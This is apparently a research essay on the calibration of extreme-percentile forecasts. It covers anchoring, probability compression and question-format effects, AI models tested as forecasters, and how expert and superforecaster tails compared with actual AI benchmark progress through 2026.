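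Combining several estimates doesn't correct for ranges that are too narrow. Lichtenstein and colleagues raised this concern about a 1974 study of nuclear reactor safety, which assumed 5th and 95th percentiles for failure rates at each level of the analysis. Forecasts of effective compute also combine estimates, by multiplying those for spending, hardware and algorithms. If these factors are independent and the range for each is half as wide as it should be on a log scale, the range for the product will also be half as wide as it should be.

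People's ranges are sometimes too wide. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Quantile Judgments of Lognormal Losses*, asked people to predict the losses from a future typhoon after seeing the losses from past ones. The losses followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. People's ranges from the 25th to the 75th percentile were too wide, mainly because they set the 75th percentile too high. Access to data can't fully explain why these ranges weren't too narrow, since the people who predicted consumer prices also had data.

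This matters for quantities such as METR's time horizon, which also has a long upper tail. The imaginary expert in the previous section had a median of 16 hours and an upper quartile of 32, which put the 99th percentile of a lognormal curve at 175 hours. If the expert had overstated the upper quartile by 20%, giving about 38 hours instead of 32, the 99th percentile would have been about 330 hours. An analyst who expects overprecision and widens the curve further would make this error worse. But the typhoon finding is about the middle half of the distribution, and people who overstate the 75th percentile may still understate the 99th.

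### Forecasters who get quick feedback

Weather forecasters do much better. In two experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues review, forecasters gave the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles of the next day's high temperature. The actual high fell outside that range 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in the other, compared with the 25% expected from calibrated forecasts. These forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and learn the answer a day later.

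Forecasters of world politics can be close to well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. The organisers updated everyone's scores each time a question closed. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% sure of the outcome they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time.

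Forecasts were less accurate at the extremes. Outcomes that forecasters gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time, so the alternatives happened about twice as often as stated. Outcomes they called certain happened 84% of the time. These extreme forecasts were least accurate early in the period when a question was open, and planners always need answers about next year's AI systems at that stage. The competition probably exaggerates the problem, because its sponsor avoided questions whose answer seemed less than 10% or more than 90% likely. An early forecast of 99% therefore contradicted the people who had chosen the question because its answer seemed uncertain. Forecasters might find a truly remote event easier to recognise.

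The advantage shrinks when the forecasting task changes. In another of the weather experiments, 28 forecasters predicted temperatures and rainfall up to five days ahead by giving probabilities for fixed intervals. Their combined 7th percentile was too high, since 25% of the true values fell below it. Another 25% fell above their 79th percentile, close to the 21% expected with good calibration. A single surprise rate for both ends would hide the fact that the error was almost entirely at the low end. Someone who needs only the fast tail of an AI forecast should therefore count fast and slow surprises separately.

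Longer lead times also raise the surprise rate. In a simulated factory, 32 graduate students predicted events one, two or three "days" ahead, and their surprise rates were 7%, 24% and 32%. A calibrated forecaster would have kept the same surprise rate by giving wider ranges for the more distant events, which were harder to predict. The students did not improve over the 17 simulated days.

Training reduces overconfidence but rarely eliminates it. In Alpert and Raiffa's study, two groups' surprise rate fell from 39% to 23% after they received feedback and were urged to spread their extremes. Another group, from a more mixed course, went from 21% to 9%. Four sessions of intensive feedback reduced the rate for a different set of students from 39% to 12%, still six times the calibrated rate of 2%. In the geopolitical competition, an hour of training roughly halved the overconfidence of people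 working alone, from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0, and the benefit lasted the year. Further years of experience brought no measurable improvement.

These skills carry over only partly to new kinds of question. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people in calibration and found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others. So a good record on short-term political questions is some evidence that a forecaster's 5th percentile for AI progress deserves attention, but it doesn't show that the percentile is calibrated. Forecasters also get less feedback on AI than on rain, because big advances are rarer and each answer may take a year or more to arrive.

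### AI models as forecasters

A planner could also ask an AI model for extreme percentiles. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 questions with numerical answers, drawn from news articles about matters that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, models could search about 320,000 older articles before giving a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time, but no model's ranges contained it that often.

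| Model | True values inside the 90% range | Surprise rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% | 26.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% | 38.5% |

If the errors are normal on a log scale, Gemini's ranges should have been about 1.3 times as wide and DeepSeek's 1.9 times. In laboratory tests, people's 90% ranges usually contain the truth only 30% to 60% of the time. The models look better than that, but no people answered these questions. Some misses may also be due more to a failed search than to a narrow view of the future, since one sample question asks how many deaths officials had confirmed in an air crash.

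Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. The models widened their ranges as the target rose, but not by enough, and the shortfall was largest at 95%, the range with the most extreme percentiles. Size mattered too, as most models' ranges contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Training compute can be 10²⁶ operations or more, so asking models for its logarithm would be sensible, although the benchmark didn't test whether that helps.

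Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same developer. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested and may have closed part of the gap.

Models have a practical advantage over people because an analyst can put thousands of resolved questions to a model, measure its surprise rate and widen its ranges to match. Lichtenstein and colleagues worried that human experts who suspect such a correction will start to adjust their answers in anticipation. A model that gets no feedback between questions can't do this. But the correction holds only if the test questions are as hard as the real one, and a year of AI progress may be less predictable than the average news item. The analyst would also have to measure the surprise rate again for every new model. For now, an AI model's 95th percentile is an easy-to-get second opinion that probably needs moving outwards, and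 its 99th is largely untested.

### The 1st percentile

Most of what researchers know about the 1st and 99th percentiles comes from students in the early 1970s. The experts in Cooke's database weren't asked for anything beyond the 5th and 95th. The closest evidence from professionals is the experiment with forecasts up to five days ahead. Lichtenstein and colleagues estimated a surprise rate of 30% for it, but they read the 1st and 99th percentiles off a combined curve, and no forecaster had stated them.

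Errors seem to grow as the percentiles become more extreme. In the experiment on fellow students' answers, the truth fell outside the 10th and 90th percentiles 24% of the time, close to the correct 20%. It fell outside the 1st and 99th 10% of the time, five times the correct 2%. For Alpert and Raiffa's students, the truth fell outside the 1st and 99th percentiles 23 times as often as it should have, and outside the 0.1th and 99.9th 200 times as often.

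When untrained people stated their 1st and 99th percentiles directly, the truth fell outside that range between 7% and 48% of the time. If half of those misses were on the high side, the value they called their 99th percentile was really between about the 76th and the 96th. Errors of that size would lead the imaginary expert, whose 99th percentile for METR's time horizon should be 175 hours, to state a value between about 34 and 100 hours.

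## How do anchoring and compression distort tail answers, and what reduces them?

People who state values tend to put their extreme percentiles too close to the middle, which makes the fast tail of a forecast too short. The usual explanation is *anchoring*, the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. Stating probabilities instead tends to make the tail too fat because of *compression*, the habit of reporting small probabilities as larger, and large ones as smaller, than they are.

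### Anchoring on a best guess

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

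Tversky and Kahneman thought the same process makes people's ranges too narrow. Someone estimating the 90th percentile of a stock index starts from a best guess and moves upward until the value seems high enough. If people usually stop too early, their 90th percentile will be too low and their 10th too high. The imaginary expert from the earlier sections would start from 16 hours, their median for METR's longest published time horizon.

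Later work challenged this account for supplied numbers and for best guesses. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than a given figure. The figure affected later estimates of the gate's height much more than its width. If people had only adjusted from the number they had in mind, both estimates should have moved. Strack and Mussweiler concluded that the comparison makes people recall facts that fit the number. So a facilitator who mentions a 100-hour time horizon may change which evidence the expert thinks of, and telling the expert to ignore the figure won't undo that.

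*Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments with 550 people, in which one group gave a best guess before the range and another gave it afterwards. The order made no difference to how well calibrated the ranges were. If giving a best guess makes ranges narrow, stating the range first should have helped. The result counts against changing the order as a remedy, but it doesn't refute the anchoring account, because people may silently form a best guess before they state any bounds.

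### Compression on the log-odds scale

Compression has a simple model, a straight line on the log-odds scale. Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney use it in *Ubiquitous Log Odds* (2012):

logit(reported) = g × logit(true) + (1 − g) × logit(anchor)

Here logit(p) is the log-odds of p, and g is how strongly the answer responds to the true probability. The anchor is the probability that people report without distortion. Every answer is accurate if g is 1, while people give the anchor regardless of the true probability if g is 0. Nobody knows the true probability in a forecast of AI progress, so "true" has to mean what the forecaster would say if they could express their belief without distortion.

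With an anchor of 50%, the last term is zero, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. A true 1% has log-odds of −4.6. Multiplying by g = 0.7 gives −3.2, which is a probability of 3.9%.

| True probability | Reported, anchor 50% | Reported, anchor 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 11.3% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 34% |

A distortion of a few percentage points can be large as a ratio, and ratios matter more for many decisions. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run a large forecasting tournament on existential risk, explains why in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Expected damage is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would cause, so a tenfold difference in probability becomes a tenfold difference in expected damage. By the same reasoning, a planner who hears 3.9% instead of 1%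 will overstate the expected damage almost fourfold.

The pattern appears even when people don't know the true probabilities. In *Expectation formation in an evolving game of uncertainty* (Foster, Frijters and colleagues, 2018), people bet on cars in a computer race. Before the start and at three pit stops, participants said how many times out of 1,000 their car would win from that position. The experimenters simulated each race many times from each pit stop to find the true figure. Participants overstated low chances and understated high ones. They improved only slightly over six races, and those who felt less sure of their estimates responded less to real changes in the odds. Expertise in probability may not help much. Foster and colleagues recount a 1948 experiment in which university teachers of mathematics, statistics and psychology showed the same distortion as students.

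The formula is only an approximation. Foster and colleagues fitted four curves, and the best was one that the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998, which isn't a straight line in log-odds. Random error also accounts for some of the compression in group averages. Suppose everyone in a group believes the probability is 1%, but their stated odds are typically off by a factor of 4.5 in either direction. The average answer is then 2.6%, because upward errors are larger in percentage points than downward ones, but the median is still 1%.

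### One belief, two answers

The same people make tails both too short and too fat because their answers move toward the middle of whatever scale they are using. Values move toward the best guess, which makes tails too short, and probabilities move toward 50% or some other familiar number, which makes tails too fat.

Suppose the imaginary expert's belief puts a 1% chance on a time horizon above 175 hours. When a facilitator asks for the 99th percentile, the expert anchors on the median of 16 hours, adjusts too little, and says 87 hours, which is the 95th percentile of that belief. When the facilitator asks instead for the chance of exceeding 175 hours, compression leads the expert to overstate it as 3.9%. An analyst who fits a normal curve on the log scale to that answer and the median gets a 99th percentile of about 370 hours, more than four times the 87 hours the same expert gave when asked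 directly.

Tversky and Kahneman found both errors in one experiment with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group stated the 10th or 90th percentile of each. The truth should have fallen beyond those values 10% of the time but did so 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median answers and judged how likely the truth was to lie beyond them. They answered 34% on average, but the truth lay beyond those values 26% of the time. The second group overstated the probabilities, but by much less than the first group had understated them.

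Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, tested more closely whether the format causes the difference. Twenty students gave ranges for the populations of countries, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. Twenty others saw those ranges and stated the probability that each contained the true value. The second group was much less overconfident, although its probabilities were still about 10 percentage points too high on average. When this group then produced its own ranges, it became as overconfident as the first. Since the same people did worse when the format changed, a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. In two further experiments, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that judging ranges instead of producing them "almost abolished" the overconfidence.

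Hansson and colleagues explain the difference without anchoring. In their model, people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative of all such cases. Someone guessing Burma's population might think of four other Asian countries. If they are given a range, the share of the four that falls inside it is a nearly unbiased estimate of the probability that Burma's population does too. But if they have to produce the range themselves, the spread of four cases is usually too narrow and often in the wrong place, so a 50% range contains the true value only about 34% of the time.

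Relying on a few remembered cases causes larger errors at extreme percentiles. If a new case is as likely as any of the n remembered ones to be the largest, it exceeds all of them with probability 1/(n + 1). With three remembered cases, the new one falls outside their range half the time, which matches what Hansson and colleagues found when they simulated "100%" ranges. A forecaster who remembers four comparable years of AI progress and uses the largest gain as a 99th percentile has given the 80th. The forecaster would need to remember 99 such years for the largest gain to be a fair 99th percentile.

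Under this model, the probability format is still unreliable at 1%. With four remembered cases, 96% of people would recall no example of a 1% event and say 0%, while the rest would say 25% or more. The average would be right, but almost every individual answer would be useless. The model also doesn't explain why people overstate rare events, so compression must have some other cause. The experiments on ranges tested students on geography at confidence levels far from a 1% tail, so they provide limited evidence about AI forecasts. The evidence that people choose values too close to the middle is therefore stronger than the evidence about how they would judge a 1% event.

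### How the bins change the answer

When a question divides the possible values into bins, the number of bins can act as an anchor. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean toward an equal split across whatever categories the analyst lists, which would be about 14% each for seven bins.

Suppose this bias leads the imaginary expert to report a weighted average of their belief (80%) and an equal split across the bins (20%). The expert believes there is a 2% chance of a time horizon above 128 hours. With seven bins, only one of them above 128 hours, the expert reports 4.5% for that bin. If the analyst splits that bin in two, the expert reports a total of 6.6% for the same outcomes. Splitting it into four instead raises the total to 9.6%.

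This might be part of the reason that SPIES, the method that asks for a percentage in every bin, gives wider ranges. Extra bins in the tails help people whose ranges would otherwise be too narrow, whether or not they think harder about unlikely outcomes. But the analyst's choice of bins can then have a large effect on the fast tail. An analyst can measure that effect by giving random halves of a panel different bins and comparing the total percentage each half puts above the same value.

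LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match. On average, experts expected 23% to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that even the slow scenario has AI handling about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. The question offered nothing slower, which may have made experts treat that much progress as a minimum. Connacher Murphy, a LEAP author, replied that "best match" also covers outcomes beyond either end, and that the question wasn't meant to capture extreme possibilities. Measuring how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers would require a second version with different scenarios.

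### Percentages against "1 in X"

The largest format effect comes from a public survey attached to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) debated threats to humanity for four months. The survey asked 912 college graduates some of the same questions. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 6% for the specialists.

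In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten example events with their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

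Compression of ordinary strength can't explain this. If g is 0.7 and the percentage format has an anchor of 50%, the anchor in the new format would have to be about 1 in 50 quintillion. If g is 0.1, an anchor of about 1 in 4 million is enough, which is well within the range of the examples. But then nine tenths of each answer, on the log-odds scale, comes from the anchor and one tenth from the person's belief. It seems more likely that many participants had no number in mind, but thought extinction very unlikely and expressed this as a few percent on one scale and one in many millions on the other.

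The survey can't show which answer was more accurate, because nobody knows the true probability. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so either could have caused the drop. The examples may have helped people who don't know how to express a tiny probability, or they may have suggested that tiny answers were expected. To separate these explanations, researchers would need at least four randomly assigned groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or "1 in X") and examples (with or without). To show that one format is more accurate, they would also need to ask about events whose frequencies they know.

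Only the public sample answered in both formats, so the size of the effect on experts is unknown. Experts have usually thought about the question before, and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities, so I expect a much smaller but nonzero shift in both groups. The tournament's background material on AI risk also gave participants possible anchors. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%, and the specialists' final median for extinction from AI was 3%.

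A question about next year's time horizon should be less exposed to these distortions than one about extinction, because the forecaster has a trend to work from and probabilities of 1% or 5% are much more familiar than one in 15 million.

### The format effect among AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers show that question format also affects the answers of people with relevant expertise. Some respondents give the year by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving. Others give the probability that it arrives within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey assigned each respondent to one format at random, so the format caused the difference between the groups.

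*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that survey, in which the milestone was AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date with a 50% chance of reaching it was 17 years away for researchers who gave years and 34 years away for those who gave probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found that timelines in the 2019 survey were 57% shorter when researchers gave years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found format effects in all the prediction questions in the 2016 survey. The organisers don't know which format is more accurate, so they average the two.

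The 50% date moved by a factor of two, which the laboratory results wouldn't predict. Anchoring on a median should narrow the range around it, and compression toward 50% should leave the 50% date unchanged. An anchor below 50% could produce the shift. With g = 0.7 and an anchor of 10%, researchers who believe 50% say 34%, so their stated probability reaches 50% only at a later date. Alternatively, researchers who give years may be drawn toward the present. The surveys can't separate these explanations, and since their questions never go below a 10% chance, they provide little evidence about how format affects a 1% or 5% tail.

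The effect isn't universal. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI will have subjective experience. Median forecasts did not differ significantly between people who gave years and people who gave probabilities. The researchers' early forecasts also roughly agreed. Those who gave years had a median of 2030 for a 10% chance, while those who gave probabilities had medians of 1% for 2024 and 25% for 2034. However, people who gave years could not answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier.

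Wording can matter more than format. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for automating all occupations was about 70 years later than the 50% date for AI that outperforms people at all tasks, although the two seem nearly equivalent. The questions differed in other ways too, so one word doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a facilitator should settle what counts as the event before choosing whether to ask for years or probabilities.

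### Which remedies work

Asking for the extremes before the median has the least support. Mandel and colleagues found no benefit from asking for the range first, and in the older experiment on fellow students' answers, the surprise rate was twice as high when people gave the extremes first.

There is better evidence for having people think of reasons they might be wrong. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) had people choose between two answers to general-knowledge questions. Calibration improved when people wrote down reasons against their chosen answer, but not when they wrote reasons for it. The equivalent for rapid AI progress is to ask experts why progress might exceed their 95th percentile. In the feedback step of bisection, experts do the opposite and explain why the quantity is unlikely to be that large, which could make an already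 narrow range narrower. But people in the 1980 experiments didn't give ranges, so we don't know how much listing reasons would raise a 99th percentile.

In a "premortem", the expert supposes that the forecast has already failed and explains how. Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, found that this lowered people's confidence in a plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence isn't necessarily better calibrated. An expert who has just described how AI reached a 200-hour time horizon will probably raise their 99th percentile, which helps if it was too low. But if the question asks for the probability of exceeding 200 hours, the exercise could inflate an answer that is already too high. I would therefore use premortems only when experts state values rather than probabilities.

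A ladder of reference events gives people something to compare a small probability with, and the Forecasting Research Institute has planned to test this. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) note that people often treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then overstate its probability. They proposed asking whether a risk is more or less likely than a lightning strike, checking whether top forecasters' tiny probabilities are consistent with one another, and using simulated worlds, where researchers can know the true probabilities. In November 2025, Murphy wrote that LEAP includes tests of framing and that results would follow.

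Until such results are available, the "1 in X" survey is a reason for caution. It shows that a format with a ladder can change answers enormously, but not that it brings them closer to the truth. A ladder for a 1% or 5% forecast of AI progress shouldn't include events as rare as a newborn becoming president. Coin tosses cover the right range, since the chance of four heads in a row is about 6%, five about 3%, and seven about 0.8%.

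Feedback training has the best record of reducing surprise rates. It roughly halved them in Alpert and Raiffa's larger comparison, but they remained well above the correct level. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a calibration game that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, commissioned for its staff. The case for training is weaker for rare events. Even *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), which defends superforecasting against critics who study extreme risks, leaves open how much the methods improve judgments of rare, high-impact events.

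An analyst can also correct the answers afterwards, by widening ranges according to the expert's past errors. The psychologist Jon Baron, whose comments appear in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges*, doubts that any mathematical fix will work consistently, because the problem is psychological. The result also depends heavily on how much the analyst widens the range. If the imaginary expert gives 87 hours as a 99th percentile, stretching its distance from the median by a factor of 1.2 on the log scale gives 122 hours, and a factor of 1.7 gives 283. The analyst will have too few past errors at the 99th percentile to choose between those factors. With twenty seed questions, an average of only 0.4 true values would fall outside even a perfectly calibrated expert's 1st to 99th percentile range, so the analyst has to estimate the factor from less extreme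 percentiles and hope that it also applies to the tails.

Undoing compression with the formula has the same weakness. If g is 0.7 and the anchor is 50%, a reported 3.9% implies a belief of 1%. With the same anchor, it implies 0.5% if g is 0.6 and 1.8% if g is 0.8. If g is 0.7 but the anchor is 10%, it implies 2.5%. An analyst who knows g and the anchor only roughly can't tell whether the expert believes 0.5% or 2.5%.

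Another approach is to remove the numbers that might act as anchors. *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2019) proposes paying people for several point predictions of the same quantity, without giving them any values or probabilities to respond to. This avoids anchors from the facilitator, but people can still anchor on their own best guess, and a few predictions only partly reveal a distribution.

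The best-tested remedy for narrow ranges is to have people judge a range instead of producing one. For AI forecasts, one group of experts could state 95th and 99th percentiles, and a second group could estimate the probability of exceeding each value without being told which percentile it represents. If the second group gives a 10% chance of exceeding the first group's 99th percentile, that value is probably too low, although compression may have inflated the 10%. Under the formula with g = 0.7 and an anchor of 50%, a reported 10% corresponds to a belief of about 4%, which is still four times the 1% implied by the first group's forecast.

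## Did forecasters' tails contain the AI progress that followed?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks since 2021, but only some of the results fell beyond the fast tail of the forecast. A result above a forecaster's median is unremarkable, and many AI forecasters never stated a 95th percentile to compare results with.

### A 2021 contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley asked for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave full probability distributions and competed for $5,000 per question. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results.

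The forecasters expected scores of 12.7% on MATH, a set of math contest problems, and 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tail of the combined forecast. Progress was somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark and somewhat slower on a robustness test, which uses images designed to fool the system. Those two results were much less surprising because forecasters had given nearby values a noticeable probability.

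The record on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to rise by 0.7 units of log-odds, but it rose by 2.6. Nearly all of that gain came in one jump from a single system, Google's Minerva, whose result appeared on the day the forecasts resolved. If they had resolved a day earlier, when the record was still about 7%, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic. When progress comes in jumps, a difference of a few days can determine whether a forecast for a single date looks excellent or terrible.

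Hypermind's interface partly caused the narrow tails, because it limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, later estimated a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside Lifland's own 90% range if the interface had allowed any width. Lifland was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have exceeded the 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good track record, for a forecast in a tool without such limits. A MATH score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so it would presumably have been far out in the tail of a forecast for 2022.

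In July 2022, Steinhardt also published forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters had a month longer to decide. Their range for MATH contained the result, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Two good results don't establish that Steinhardt was calibrated, but they do show that an informed person could give reasonable ranges in the same year that a paid crowd missed badly.

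### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results. Three are benchmark scores, including one on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. The fourth is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a level AI systems reached in July 2025.

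| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Only one of the eight probabilities is below 5%. If each is the chance of AI doing at least as well as it did, the three benchmark scores fell between the 80th and 93rd percentiles of the superforecasters' distributions, so a 95th percentile would have contained them. The experts' forecasts would have contained the results on all four questions at the same level. The clear tail failure is the superforecasters' forecast for the Olympiad, though that result came no earlier than the 1st percentile of their arrival date.

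The superforecasters' first answers were worse than those in the table. In the opening stage, around July 2022, their 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. They had not allowed for Minerva, and the record had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. Steinhardt suggests that some superforecasters may have run out of time, and that experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva.

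### Why multiplying the four probabilities misleads

If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them would be the product of their probabilities, which is about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. Both figures make the forecasters look far worse than the evidence supports.

Part of the problem is that a product of several probabilities is small even when nothing unusual has happened. Four results exactly at the median have a product of 6%. For a calibrated forecaster, each of these tail probabilities is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The chance that the product of four independent ones is x or less is therefore:

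P(product ≤ x) = x × (1 + L + L²/2 + L³/6), where L = −ln x

A calibrated group would get a product as low as the experts' about 13% of the time, which is unremarkable. It would get one as low as the superforecasters' about 0.8% of the time. That is still strong evidence against calibration, but about 250 times weaker than the product seems to imply.

The results were also far from independent, because a single advance or a surge in investment can raise every score at once. By mid-2023, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training in mathematics held the record on MATH.

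Suppose forecasters give a 10% chance to a "fast" world, in which each of the four results has a 70% chance, and a 90% chance to a "slow" world, in which each has a 3% chance. Within each world, the results are independent. The overall chance of each result is then 9.7%, the same as the superforecasters' average. If the results were also independent overall, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 11,000. But it is 2.4%, because the fast world makes all of them more likely at once. In the extreme case, where the Olympiad medal guarantees the other three results, the chance of all four is the chance of the medal, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The tournament's four results are therefore closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

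### The expert panel since 2025

The most widely quoted misses come from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel. In mid-2025 the median expert predicted a best score of 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might take a doctoral student in mathematics several days. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who is on the panel, was more optimistic than most but predicted only 32% for the end of 2026.

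This was a large error in the median, but LEAP asked only for quartiles, so there is no 95th percentile to check. A 95th percentile for 2030 would probably have been fairly high. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of experts had a median of at least 90%. Each of those experts gave scores that high at least a 50% chance, so the panel's average probability was at least 11%. The score's early arrival is more surprising, and testing whether forecasters' tails contained it would require the 95th percentile for 2026 or 2027.

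The programming forecasts failed even sooner. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, LEAP asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a top score of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. The test is coarse. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, it had only 15 problems, so each would be worth nearly 7 points. Even so, a score that the median expert expected to take five years took weeks. Forecasts also varied widely, and a quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60% by 2030.

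LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems, shows that a forecast can depend on the question's resolution rule as well as on the capability it seems to measure. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for a result of this kind was about 2054. In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, but Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

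Yet LEAP's 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no". It counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he found this rule and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that many others with low forecasts made the same point. Todd gave 7% by December 2027 and now calls that "woefully off", but a 7% forecast would score well under LEAP's rules. The panel's 10% can't be used as evidence about its fast tail, because nobody knows how much of the remaining 90% came from doubt that a problem would be solved and how much came from knowledge of the rules.

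In spring 2026, LEAP asked forecasters to predict the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

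Those medians were reasonable extrapolations. At one doubling every 196 days, a record of 1.5 hours on April 20 would grow to 3.7 hours by December 31. The new result was about double the old record, or nearly seven months of progress at that pace, although the 1.5-hour record may already have been a few months old. Again, nobody had stated a 95th percentile. Todd had predicted 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and in October he considered that prediction on track.

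### Cotra's range for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 forecast of the 50% time horizon is more informative about tails because it gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours, a median of 24 and an 80th percentile of 40. By March, after METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too low and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could measure it. One reason was that, of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, though only four reliably.

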